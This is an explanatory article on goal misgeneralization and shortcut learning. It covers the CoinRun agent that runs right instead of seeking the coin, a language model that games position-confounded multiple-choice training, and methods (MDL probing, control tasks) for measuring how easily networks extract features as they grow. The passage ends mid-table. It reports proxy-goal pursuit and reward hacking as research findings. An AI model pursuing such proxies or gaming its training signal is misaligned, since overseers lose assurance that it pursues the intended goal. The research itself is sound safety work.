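# Model size and the relative ease of learning intended and spurious features

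## Two features that fit the same training data

A neural network learns from examples. A training procedure gives it inputs, compares its outputs with the correct labels (or, in reinforcement learning, gives it a numerical reward for what it does), and adjusts the network's internal numbers in small steps to match more labels or increase the reward. A label gives the correct answer but not the reason it is correct. In many training sets, several properties of the input occur with the correct answer, so a network can perform perfectly in training by using a property its designers didn't intend it to use. This goes unnoticed until the network receives inputs where that property and the intended one no longer occur together.

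The *intended feature* (t in formulas, also called the target or core feature) is the property that designers want the model to act on. A *spurious feature*, or shortcut (s), correlates with the intended feature in training but may not do so later. When both fit the training data equally well, networks tend to adopt whichever is easier to extract. It is much less clear how that difference in ease changes as networks grow, and most controlled experiments use networks far smaller than those companies deploy.

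### The coin at the end of the level

In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe and colleagues (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform video game, to test how well agents play levels they did not see in training. The character starts at the far left and must get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward. A program generates the levels, so researchers can make as many as they need.

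In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used the game to test which goal an agent learns. They trained a network on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million time steps. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, and touching it earned 10 points, the only reward. When they then moved the coin to a random reachable spot, the agent still handled the obstacles competently, but it ran to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin.

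"Get the coin" and "move right" are different goals, but in the training levels every run that achieved one also achieved the other, so both earned the same reward. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the coin experiment as an example of *goal misgeneralization*, in which a system draws the wrong general lesson from its training data. The report distinguishes this from goal misspecification, in which developers give the system an imperfect proxy for what they want; in the coin experiment, the reward was correct. An agent that misgeneralizes in this sense stays competent in the new situation but pursues something other than the intended goal.

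The coin mattered little to the trained agent. A character that cannot see the coin will still sometimes bump into it on its way right, so the raw success rate means little by itself. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), a follow-up study, put that accidental rate at 55.50% of levels, compared with 59.13% for an agent with the standard training. The 3.63-point difference may come only from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, and the agent did not seek out the coin when it ran past.

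The network was able to learn about coins. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agent's behaviour on the test levels improved greatly. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, replicated the original failure and then spread the training coins over the rightmost 20% of each level, after which the agent went for coins wherever they were. The shortcut is sometimes harder to remove. Langosco and colleagues also trained a mouse to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze. When they scattered the cheese over a growing region around that corner, the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

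Langosco and colleagues remark that moving right "appears to be easier for the agent to learn". They offer two general reasons why a proxy might be easier to learn than the real goal. It may rest on simpler features, or on ones that the network's architecture and training favour, and it may give feedback more often. This is plausible, but they didn't measure ease separately and instead inferred it from which goal the agent pursued. The explanation is therefore circular until someone measures how easy each feature is to learn on its own.

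"Two features" is also a simplification, because the wall beside the coin was a third candidate. Langosco and colleagues tested it by making that wall permeable. The agent ran straight through in all 114 trials, so its behaviour tracked direction rather than the wall. Yet the critic, the part of the same network that estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, so one training run had produced two different shortcuts.

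### Ambiguous data and the four kinds of example

In *ambiguous training data*, the intended and spurious features always agree, so either one fits. For reinforcement learning, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines this exactly. A training environment is ambiguous between two objectives if, on every training distribution, both have the same set of optimal policies (a policy is a rule for choosing actions). *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) uses a weaker, one-sided condition on single levels. A level fails to distinguish a proxy from the true goal if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. Training on such a level gives no signal against the proxy, even if other policies are also optimal for the true goal.

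The same ambiguity arises outside video games. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* points out that when people train a system to answer questions and every label is correct, "predict the correct label" and "predict the label that the human engineer would give" are both optimal in training. In a cruder case with language models, from *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), the correct option in a multiple-choice training set was always A, and the trained model chose answers by position. In Brown and Young's *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents learn to reach an object of one colour and one shape in a maze, so colour and shape fit the training data equally well.

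We can tell which feature a model has adopted only by testing it on inputs where the features disagree. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) sorts all possible examples into four kinds, according to which features are present. One of its tasks is to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The intended feature is that the verb agrees with its subject, and one spurious feature is that the noun just before the verb is singular. The sentences below are simplified variants of the paper's.

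| Kind of example | Sentence | Verb agrees (t) | Preceding noun singular (s) | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both features | The teachers of the lawyer help the student. | yes | yes | grammatical |
| Neither feature | The teachers of the lawyers helps the student. | no | no | ungrammatical |
| Spurious only | The teachers of the lawyer helps the student. | no | yes | ungrammatical |
| Intended only | The teachers of the lawyers help the student. | yes | no | grammatical |

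A training set with only the first two kinds is fully ambiguous. The features point to different answers on the other two kinds, which serve as *conflict inputs* at test time. For example, a model that calls "The teachers of the lawyer helps the student" grammatical is following the singular noun. The levels with a moved coin served the same purpose in CoinRun.

The training set can also include spurious-only examples, called *counterexamples*, which are evidence against the shortcut. Their share of the data is the counterexample rate. Lovering and colleagues varied this rate from 0 to 50% and left intended-only examples out of training, arguing that real datasets always contain some shortcuts and that people usually fix them by adding evidence against them. Real data tend to lie between full ambiguity and a clean separation. In a widely used training set for judging whether one sentence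 follows from another, 90% of the pairs in which all the words of one sentence appear in the other were labeled "entailment". After training on it, the language model BERT still treated "the lawyer followed the judge" as implying "the judge followed the lawyer".

Counterexamples do not always work, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove one reason why they can fail. Suppose the return (the total reward) is on a scale from 0 to 1, and training stops somewhere within a margin ε of the best possible average. If the levels that distinguish the two goals make up a share of at most ε, a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere can still fall within the margin, because its losses on those rare levels barely lower the average. The theorem establishes only that such a policy is among the acceptable outcomes. Which of them a network reaches depends on its *inductive bias*, i.e. its built-in or acquired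 leaning towards some solutions over others, so the relative ease of learning the two features matters here. A 2% share of counterexamples greatly changed the CoinRun agent's behaviour, but a 10% share was not enough to correct BERT's.

### What a pretrained model already has

The CoinRun agent was trained from scratch, whereas modern language models have already been trained on text before they learn a particular task. In *pretraining*, developers train a network on a very large body of text to predict missing or upcoming words. In *fine-tuning*, they continue the training on a much smaller set of examples for one task. As a network processes an input, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called *activations*, which form the network's internal representation of the input. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a *probe*, to predict a feature from the activations.

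Before fine-tuning begins, pretraining has therefore already determined much of what will be easy or hard to learn. But a fine-tuned model will not necessarily use every feature that a probe can find. Probes could recover who did what to whom from BERT's representations with over 90% accuracy, and the lawyer-and-judge sentence requires only that information. Warstadt and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, distinguish learning to extract a feature from acquiring a bias towards using it when generalizing. BERT had the better feature available but relied on the worse one, and Lovering and colleagues proposed that it did so because the worse one was easier to extract.

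### What grows when a model grows

"Model size" usually means the number of *parameters*, the adjustable numbers that training sets. That number depends on the network's *width*, which is how many values each layer computes for each token (a word or a piece of one), and its *depth*, which is the number of layers. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an open family of language models, has 28 layers, each of which computes 3,584 values per token. Two models with the same parameter count can be wide and shallow or narrow and deep, and there is no reason to assume that the same features would be easy for both to learn.

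Larger language models are normally pretrained on more data, so a comparison between a small model and a large one also compares two amounts of pretraining. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, notes that the standard recipe for using a computing budget efficiently increases parameters and training tokens in equal proportion, which makes parameter count alone an ambiguous measure of how capable a model is. Attributing a difference to size itself requires training the models on the same data.

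### Why only the ratio matters

Features get easier to read as language models grow. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes to tell true statements from false ones on Qwen2.5 models of seven sizes. On the smallest, with 0.5 billion parameters, a probe needed about 8,200 labelled examples to get halfway from chance to its lowest achievable error on that model. On the largest, with 72 billion, it needed 240. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, found a similar trend across 25 models for grammaticality, a more abstract property. Probes separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in 13.4% of datasets for the smallest model, with 14 million parameters, and in 94.0% for one with 14 billion.

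Larger models find the intended feature more easily, but they may also find shortcuts more easily, so they will not necessarily rely on shortcuts less. Which of two features a network learns depends partly on their relative ease. Lovering and colleagues measure ease by *description length* (MDL), the number of bits needed to transmit a feature's labels to someone who has the model's representation. They estimate it by training classifiers on successively larger portions of the data. An easier feature takes fewer bits. *Relative extractability* is MDL(s) divided by MDL(t), where s is the spurious feature and t the intended one, so it is below 1 when the spurious feature is easier. Its base-2 logarithm, the *ease gap*, is zero when the features are equally easy and falls by one each time MDL(t)/MDL(s) doubles.

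In a hypothetical example, a small model needs 800 bits for the intended feature and 200 for the spurious one, and any of three larger models might replace it.

| Model | Intended feature (bits) | Spurious feature (bits) | Relative extractability | Ease gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 800 | 200 | 0.25 | −2 |
| Larger, gap unchanged | 400 | 100 | 0.25 | −2 |
| Larger, gap narrower | 200 | 100 | 0.5 | −1 |
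| Larger, gap wider | 600 | 50 | 0.083 | −3.6 |

Both features are easier for each of the three larger models than for the small one. A researcher who measured only the intended feature would report progress in all three cases, even though in the last one the shortcut goes from four times as easy as the intended feature to twelve times as easy. Using the difference in bits instead of the ratio does not help. The difference is 600 for the small model and 300, 100 and 550 for the larger ones, so it shrinks even in the last case, where the ratio gets worse. The choice between the two measures matters less within a single model, where Lovering and colleagues found that both tracked which features got adopted. In a fourth possible case, the ratio rises above 1 and the intended feature becomes the easier of the two.

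Relative extractability could rise, fall or stay the same as models grow, and measuring one feature at a time cannot settle which. In Wu and Wei's fits, the number of labels needed to get halfway is inversely proportional to the square root of model size for every task. If that held exactly, a feature that took four times as many labels as another in a small model would also take four times as many in a large one. But the lowest reachable error falls at a different rate for each task, so the relative ease of learning two features could still change with model size. The square-root rule is also imprecise. Between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models, it predicts a 12-fold drop in labels for the truth task, but the individual fits give a drop of about 34-fold.

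### Forecasting large models from small ones

Whether relative extractability changes with model size affects how well existing demonstrations can warn us about larger models. Each training run by Langosco and colleagues took about 30 hours on a single graphics processor, a tiny fraction of the computation used to train a current language model. If relative extractability does not change with size, a small model's preference for the shortcut is a fair forecast for a large model trained on the same ambiguous data. If the shortcut's advantage shrinks with size, the small model exaggerates the problem, and a few counterexamples that failed to correct it might be enough for a larger one. The worrying case would be an advantage that grows with size, because training data that keeps a small model on the intended goal could then fail for a large model, which would also be more capable of pursuing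 the wrong goal.

There is no general rule for how safety problems change with model size. Canale collected published trends for a range of these problems and found that they differ in direction, sometimes within one family of models. In a preprint that he cites, reliance on language shortcuts fell from 27.5% to 4.7% between the 7-billion and 72-billion-parameter versions of a vision-language model, while the tendency to side with the user about what an image shows rose from 72.4% to 95.3%. Most of the comparisons he collected cover two to five model sizes, and Canale warns that trends which reverse or bend make extrapolation from small models less reliable.

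Small models can also fail for lack of ability. Lovering and colleagues tested a simple network on top of fixed word vectors that could learn the intended feature in only 11 of 20 tasks, even when no shortcut competed with it. In the other nine, a wrong answer on a conflict input is not evidence of which feature the model prefers. A larger model might get those inputs right only because it can do the task, even if it leans towards shortcuts just as much, so comparing models of different sizes requires first checking that every model can learn each feature alone.

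## How extractability is measured, and what it depends on

When every model in a comparison can learn each feature alone, a researcher can measure how easily each feature is learned. The result depends on the model as well as the feature. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with encrypted messages. In principle, an encrypted message carries as much information about the sender's plans as the plain text, because a reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. A reader with ordinary computing power learns a lot from the plain text but almost nothing from the encrypted version.

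A probe is limited in what it can extract from a representation. Extractability therefore depends on the feature, the representation and the probe, and changing any of them can change the measurement. Researchers who compare small and large models want to change only the representation. But larger models usually compute more values per token, so a probe that takes all of them as input has more parameters, and the comparison changes the probe too.

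### Usable information

Xu and colleagues make the reader part of the definition. They start from a set of predictors, V, that the reader may use, for example all linear classifiers. A predictor outputs probabilities, and its cost on an example is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the correct label. A predictor that gives the correct label 50% pays 1 bit, and one that gives it 97% pays about 0.04 bits. H_V(Y) is the lowest average cost that predictors in V can reach without seeing the input, and H_V(Y | X) is the lowest they can reach when they see the input X. The *usable information* is the difference:

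I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Suppose a feature has two values that occur equally often. Without the input, the best prediction of its label has an average log loss of 1 bit. If the best linear classifier reduces the loss to 0.4 bits using a network's activations, the activations hold 0.6 bits of usable information for linear classifiers. If a small neural network reduces it to 0.1 bits, they hold 0.9 bits for small neural networks. When V, the set of allowed predictors, contains every possible predictor, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information, by which plain and encrypted text are equally informative.

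Processing an input can increase the usable information about its label, as decrypting a message does, even though it can never add information under the standard measure. The layers of a network can have the same effect, so a larger network may make a feature more readable to a fixed probe than a smaller network does from the same text. Usable information depends as much on the probe's abilities. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that a representation can hold a feature in such a nonlinear form that the total information is high but the usable information is low.

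The definition refers to the best predictor in V, no matter how many examples it takes to find. A linear classifier might learn to read two features perfectly but need 50 examples for one and 5,000 for the other. That difference matters when the two features compete during training, so a measure of ease should include the number of examples needed.

### Sending the labels in blocks

Description length takes this into account. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) describes a way to estimate it, called *online coding*. Alice and Bob both have a network's representations of n inputs, but only Alice has the labels, which she has to send to Bob. They agree beforehand on a type of probe, its training procedure and random starting values, and a series of cut points n₁ < n₂ < … < n. The procedure then runs as follows.

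1. Alice sends the first n₁ labels with no help from a probe. Each costs log₂ K bits, where K is the number of possible labels, so a two-way feature costs one bit per label.
2. Alice and Bob each train a probe on these n₁ examples. They have the same data and follow the same procedure, so they end up with the same probe, and Alice never has to send its weights.
3. Alice uses the probe's predictions to send the next block, up to n₂. Each label costs −log₂ of the probability that the probe gave to it.
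4. Both train a new probe on all n₂ labels, use it for the next block, and continue until Bob has everything.

The total is the online description length:

MDL = n₁ log₂ K + (n₂ − n₁) ℓ₁ + (n₃ − n₂) ℓ₂ + …

Here ℓᵢ is the probe's average loss per label on the block after nᵢ, after training on the first nᵢ labels. The probe has not yet seen the examples in that block, so the sum is much like the area under a learning curve. The sum is small if a probe can learn the feature from few examples.

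Voita and Titov wanted a measure more informative than a probe's accuracy. They tested description length on ELMo, a language model from 2018, using probes that predicted which of 45 parts of speech each word was. Probes on the first and second layers reached 97.5% and 97.3% accuracy, and the better layer changed with the random seed. The description lengths were about 96,000 and 115,000 bits, and the first layer's was shorter for all five seeds. A second code, which sends the probe's weights explicitly, gave 85,000 and 103,000 bits, so the order was the same.

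### A worked example at two model sizes

In an invented example, 1,000 binary labels are split into blocks ending at labels 100, 200, 400 and 1,000, and the spurious feature is easier to learn than the intended one. In the small model, encoding the last three blocks takes 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 bits per label for the spurious feature and 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 for the intended feature. In the large model, it takes 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01 bits per label for the spurious feature and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for the intended feature.

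| Block | Small, easy (bits) | Small, hard (bits) | Large, easy (bits) | Large, hard (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels 1–100, fixed | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Labels 101–200 | 20 | 90 | 5 | 60 |
| Labels 201–400 | 20 | 140 | 4 | 60 |
| Labels 401–1,000 | 30 | 240 | 6 | 60 |
| Total | 170 | 570 | 115 | 280 |
| Total without the first block | 70 | 470 | 15 | 180 |

Relative extractability is 170/570, or 0.30, in the small model and 115/280, or 0.41, in the large one. The ease gap goes from −1.75 to −1.28, so the shortcut's advantage appears to shrink with size. Without the first block, the same probes and losses give ratios of 0.149 in the small model and 0.083 in the large one. The ease gap then goes from −2.75 to −3.58, so the advantage appears to grow.

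The first block causes the disagreement because it adds 100 bits to every total, and no model can reduce that. The easy feature's total in the large model is 115 bits, so it can fall by only 15 more, while the hard feature's total can still fall much further. As both totals approach the 100-bit floor, their ratio approaches 1, whatever happens to the ratio of the bits above that floor. A study could therefore find that features become more equal in ease as models grow merely because of how it divided the data into blocks. Within one model, the first block adds the same amount to both totals, so it pulls their ratio towards 1 but cannot change which is lower.

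Dropping the first block has its own drawback, because the ratio is then calculated from very small numbers. If the large model's loss on the last block of the easy feature were 0.04 bits per label instead of 0.01, the ratio would be 0.18, and the advantage would seem to shrink after all. The ratio also depends on the total number of labels. With the same losses but only the first 400 labels, the ratios including the first block are 0.42 and 0.50.

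A smaller first block helps if there is enough data. Voita and Titov ended their first block at 0.1% of about 950,000 labels, so the fixed part took up roughly 5,200 of 96,000 bits. But 0.1% of 5,000 labels is five, and a probe trained on five examples can assign high probability to wrong labels and use more than one bit per label.

Researchers can also avoid using a first block. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (2020) proposes choosing a tolerated loss, ε, and counting the labels a probe needs to reach it. The result depends on ε. In the small model above, a probe for the hard feature reaches a loss of 0.7 bits with 200 labels but does not reach 0.1 bits even with 400. Wu and Wei's label counts are similar, except that their target varies with the model. If a study publishes the loss for every block, readers can work out how much its conclusion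 depends on such choices.

### Control tasks

A probe can also learn a labelling that the network does not represent. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, check for this with a control task, in which they assign each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and keep it the same wherever the word occurs. Nothing in the network's training could have taught it these tags, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorized them word by word. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

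On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The two probes did about equally well on the real task, but their selectivity, the gap between the two scores, was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the other. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised the second probe's selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss on the real task. Dropout, the most common way of restraining a probe, did not reliably increase selectivity.

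Selectivity can also change how representations compare. Linear probes for part of speech were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but their selectivity was lower (26.0 points against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to decode from the first layer, and that probes use it to predict the part of speech. Likewise, if word identity is easier to decode from a larger model, a probe's higher accuracy on a grammatical feature may come from identifying words rather than from the feature being easier to extract.

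*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind control tasks, that random labels guarantee the representation is irrelevant to the task. Its probe, which works by prompting the model, scored 74.48% on a control task with random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real tags. By Hewitt and Liang's standard it would be the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper's explanation is that the representation contains word identity, which a learner can use to look up a random tag. Control accuracy therefore depends on the representation as well as the probe.

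Some of the difficulty in measuring extractability comes from the test data. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, examined 17 common probing datasets and found that many test items also occur in the training data. In one part-of-speech dataset, simple lookup got 89.7% of the test items right. When they removed such items, probes on randomly initialized networks lost more accuracy than probes on trained networks in 11 of the 17 datasets. They conclude that an ordinary linear probe can distinguish trained from random networks once the data are clean, and that description-length probes are not inherently better. Their result applies only to comparing trained with random networks. When two features both have accuracies close to 100%, accuracy still has little room to show a difference between them.

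Control tasks remain in use with larger models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents them as a baseline for probes. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts them to two language models, Qwen 2.5 7B and LLaMA 3.1 8B. Its probes predict whether an internal state from the model's written-out reasoning will lead to success when inserted into another run. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 of the main probes outperform this control, by an average AUROC margin of 0.284 for LLaMA and 0.263 for Qwen (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation). A study of shortcuts could similarly identify what a probe might use instead of the feature and design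 a control around that.

### Probe, layer and width

Voita and Titov measured description length for real part-of-speech tags and for Hewitt and Liang's random tags. If we treat these as two competing features, the results show how much the ratio of their description lengths can vary within a single pretrained model.

| Layer and probe | Real tags (thousand bits) | Random tags (thousand bits) | Ratio |
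|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors; two hidden layers of 1,000 | 173 | 302 | 0.57 |
| Layer 1; same probe | 96 | 515 | 0.19 |
| Layer 2; same probe | 115 | 717 | 0.16 |
| Layer 1; one hidden layer of 1,000 | 88 | 477 | 0.18 |
| Layer 1; one hidden layer of 50 | 90 | 790 | 0.11 |

Voita and Titov emphasize that their conclusions are stable across probe settings, and the real tags do have shorter codelengths than the random ones in every row. But the size of the difference depends on the probe. A narrower probe leaves the codelength of the real tags almost unchanged and increases that of the random tags by about two thirds. This moves the ease gap from −2.4 to −3.1 with no change to the language model. A study that found a shift of that size between two models would have to show that the probes had not caused it.

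The width problem arises even with linear probes. To classify a binary feature, a linear probe needs one weight for each value in the activations plus an offset. It has 1,025 parameters on ELMo's 1,024 values and 3,585 on the 3,584 values of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. A linear classifier on d values can fit any assignment of two labels to d + 1 examples, unless the examples all happen to lie on one hyperplane. On Qwen2.5 it could therefore memorize all 1,000 labels of the worked example, but on a model with 256 values per token it generally could not. Memorizing the labels already sent does not shorten the code for the next block and may lengthen it, so extra width can raise or lower the measured code length. Limiting the probe's rank, as Hewitt and Liang did, restricts the probe but does not equalize the number of parameters across models, since a matrix that reduces d values to 10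 still has 10d weights.

The choice between a linear and a nonlinear probe can change which features look easier to extract. In Hewitt and Liang's tests, a nonlinear probe was barely more accurate than a linear one at identifying parts of speech. On the harder task of finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the simplest probe scored 89.0%, while probes with one and two hidden layers scored 92.3% and 93.9%. If a network stores the shortcut linearly and the intended feature nonlinearly, a linear probe will make the intended feature look harder to extract than it is for a learner that can use nonlinear features. Equivalent ways of labelling a feature can also give different results. In earlier probing work on the board game Othello, results depended on whether the researchers labelled squares by colour or relative to the player whose turn it was.

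Choosing the layer is harder when models differ in depth, because no layer of a 28-layer model obviously corresponds to the tenth layer of a 12-layer one. Using the best layer for each feature may mean reading the shortcut from one layer and the intended feature from another. Fixing one layer for both avoids this but can favour a feature that is most extractable at that layer. In ELMo, labelling phrases by grammatical type took 570,000 bits on the first layer and 680,000 on the second, while labelling named entities took almost the same on both (27,000 and 26,000).

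### Choosing the probe by its evidence

Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, argue that researchers should not fix the probe in advance. They treat the representation and the probe as one model and compute its *Bayesian evidence*, the probability that this model assigns to the observed labels before it has learned from any of them. They do this by averaging the labels' probability over all possible settings of the probe's parameters, weighted by how plausible each setting was beforehand. A probe that is too simple gives the labels a low probability because it cannot produce them. A probe that is too flexible also does, because it could have produced many other labellings just as well. For each representation, Immer and colleagues pick the probe with the highest evidence.

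In their experiments, random representations never had higher evidence than trained ones. The best probe was usually nonlinear for tasks on individual words and grammatical links, but always linear for two tasks on whole sentences. Linear probes could also overfit. On German part-of-speech data with BERT, the gap between training and test loss grew as the researchers weakened the penalty on large weights. These results count against the common practice of choosing a linear probe because it is supposedly too weak to learn anything by itself.

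The evidence is closely related to description length. By the chain rule of probability, its negative base-2 logarithm equals the number of bits needed to send the labels one at a time, with a Bayesian probe that updates after each label. The researcher doesn't need to choose an arbitrary first block, because the probe's initial assumptions determine how many bits the early labels take. The researcher still has to choose those assumptions and the family of probes, and the evidence can only be approximated for all but simple probes. Selecting the probe with the highest evidence for each representation is suitable for measuring how good the representation can be. Predicting what fine-tuning will do requires a probe that resembles fine-tuning, which may not be the one with the highest evidence.

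### When the network itself can change

All of these methods leave the network frozen and train only a classifier on top of it. Fine-tuning usually changes the network's weights, so features become easier or harder to read during training. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, measured this in BERT with a linear probe and online description length. They report *compression*, the number of bits needed to send the labels without a probe divided by the description length, so higher means easier. One shortcut feature was the word overlap that misled BERT about the lawyer and the judge. Its compression was 1.9 in pretrained BERT and 3.2 after fine-tuning on that kind of task. Several grammatical features became harder to read over the same training; for verb tense, compression fell from 3.05 to 2.38. Relative extractability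 measured before fine-tuning therefore describes only where learning starts, which is one reason why probes and fine-tuning can rank features differently.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) measures a model's inductive bias with an *inductive bias probe*, which fine-tunes the model many times on small artificial datasets. In each dataset, the correct output depends only on an underlying state of the input that the researchers choose, such as the position on an Othello board after a sequence of moves. They then check whether the fine-tuned models give the same answer to new inputs that share a state and different answers to inputs with different states. A model that generalizes in this way has an inductive bias towards the state.

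A small transformer trained to predict Othello moves proposed a legal move about 90% of the time. But compared with the same kind of network without pretraining, it was no better at treating equal boards alike (0.70 against 0.71) and worse at telling different boards apart (0.62 against 0.84). Further tests suggested that the pretrained models grouped together boards that had the same legal moves, which was all their original task required. In another experiment, a model predicted planetary orbits almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999). When it was fine-tuned to predict gravitational force, its predictions implied a different nonsensical law for each of five samples of solar systems.

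An inductive bias probe is more relevant to ambiguous data than a frozen probe because it tests how a network extrapolates from few examples. Vafa and colleagues note that when several states can be read from a network's activations, an ordinary probe cannot show which of them the network uses. But the inductive bias probe does not measure, in bits, how hard each feature is to extract. It measures the outcome that relative extractability should help predict, so testing whether extractability explains that outcome requires both measurements.

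### Features that a probe can read but the network does not use

Mendelson and Belinkov's main experiment measures both how easily a shortcut can be read from a model's activations and how much the same model relies on it. They tested several methods for reducing this reliance, in which a weak model learns the shortcut and training then puts less weight on examples the weak model already gets right. On conflict inputs like the lawyer-and-judge pair, ordinary fine-tuned BERT got 38.9% right, with a compression of 3.2 for the overlap feature. A model trained with one of the most successful methods got 74.0% right, with a compression of 4.9. This model relied on the shortcut much less, but the shortcut was easier to read from its activations.

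The correlation between reduced reliance on a shortcut and the shortcut's readability was positive in six of seven combinations of dataset and shortcut. Each correlation covers only six to eight models, and there were exceptions. On one dataset, two methods reduced reliance on word overlap and also made the overlap harder to read. But raising the strength of a single method step by step made the shortcut steadily more readable, which is better evidence than a comparison between different methods. Mendelson and Belinkov do not establish the cause, but one possibility is that a network has to detect overlap to discount it. Whatever the cause, a researcher who measured extractability only after training could easily draw the wrong conclusion about which feature the model had adopted.

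Readability can also differ between features that a network uses equally. Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to compute several features. Even after the networks had learned all of them, their internal representations were biased towards some features, depending on how complex each feature was, when the network had learned it and how often it occurred in the data. The networks needed the simple and complex features equally to produce their outputs, so the difference in the representations is not evidence of a difference in use.

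This is partly because networks tend to learn simpler features first, and features learned earlier take up more of the representation. *Representation biases* (2025) reports that pretraining on the hard feature reversed this order and narrowed the gap between the two features but did not close it. Another reason may be that a network can represent a nonlinear feature in several non-equivalent ways, whereas the natural ways of representing a linear feature are all equivalent up to a linear transformation. The ease gap in a pretrained model may therefore partly reflect which feature the model learned first. The gap would still matter for a learner that starts from this representation, even if the pretrained model had relied on both features equally.

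## Experiments in which the easier feature is adopted

The main evidence that networks adopt the easier of two features comes from two studies, one of image classifiers and one of language models. Both measured how easy each feature was to learn on its own, then checked which one a network adopted. This avoids the circularity in the explanation of CoinRun, where Langosco and colleagues inferred ease from the agent's behaviour. Neither study set out to compare model sizes.

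### Colour, shape and texture

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, generated 100,000 images, each showing one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours. They fitted linear classifiers to the upper layers of two image-recognition networks, AlexNet and the much deeper ResNet-50, before any training, when the weights were still random. In both networks, colour was the easiest feature to read, followed by shape and then texture. Random weights still pass on much of the image, and a linear classifier could read colour perfectly from AlexNet's last convolutional layer.

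They then trained the networks on images in which shape always went together with either colour or texture. For example, every triangle might be red and every trapezoid orange, so either feature was enough to predict the label. Afterwards, they fitted new linear classifiers on images in which the features varied independently. Colour was always much easier to read than shape, and shape was much easier to read than texture, the same order as in the untrained networks.

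Training can partly erase a feature that would have solved the task, leaving it harder to read from some of the network's layers than before training. After AlexNet was trained on data in which shape and colour each predicted every label, shape was harder to read from two layers than it had been with random weights. When texture competed with shape, texture was also harder to read from one layer than in the untrained network.

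These image experiments measure only what a classifier can decode from the network, not which feature the network's answers follow. Hermann and Lampinen cite earlier findings that networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, tended to classify objects by texture even though shape was easier to decode from their convolutional layers. ImageNet does not control how well each feature predicts the label, so one possible reason is that texture predicted it better.

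### An easier feature that is less reliable

Hermann and Lampinen also tested behaviour directly, using two features that could differ in reliability. Each input was a list of 32 ones and zeros. Half of the list carried an easy feature, which a single linear layer can extract. The other half carried a hard one, whether two particular digits differ, which no linear classifier can compute. The hard feature matched the label in 90% of cases, and they varied the easy feature's match rate, or *predictivity*, from 50% to 100%. They trained a five-layer network on 256 examples, then tested its reliance on each feature on data where the other carried no information.

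When the easy feature was only slightly better than chance, the network relied on the hard one. But when the easy feature was 80% reliable, the network relied on it more, even though the hard feature was still more reliable. This reduced accuracy, because the best possible rule in this setup is to follow the hard feature, which is more likely to be right whenever the two disagree.

The model also seems to have represented the hard feature poorly when it wasn't using it. Even a nonlinear classifier trained on 2,048 examples recovered the feature only slightly better than a linear one.

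In a run with the easy feature at 65%, a linear classifier could already read it with about 75% accuracy before training, while the hard feature was at chance. The network learned the easy feature first, then relied on it less as it learned the hard one. So a network's early reliance on an easy feature can decline if that feature is unreliable enough.

### Sequences of ten symbols

Lovering and colleagues made the intended feature perfectly reliable and varied how hard it was to learn. In their synthetic task, the inputs were sequences of ten numbers from a vocabulary of 50,000, and the learner was a small LSTM, a type of network that reads a sequence one item at a time. The spurious feature was always the presence of the number 2. They tried four intended features, whose description lengths are listed below in thousands of bits.

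| Intended feature | MDL(s) | MDL(t) | Relative extractability | Ease gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sequence contains a 1 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 1.259 | +0.3 |
| The first two numbers are equal | 0.42 | 175.74 | 0.002 | −8.7 |
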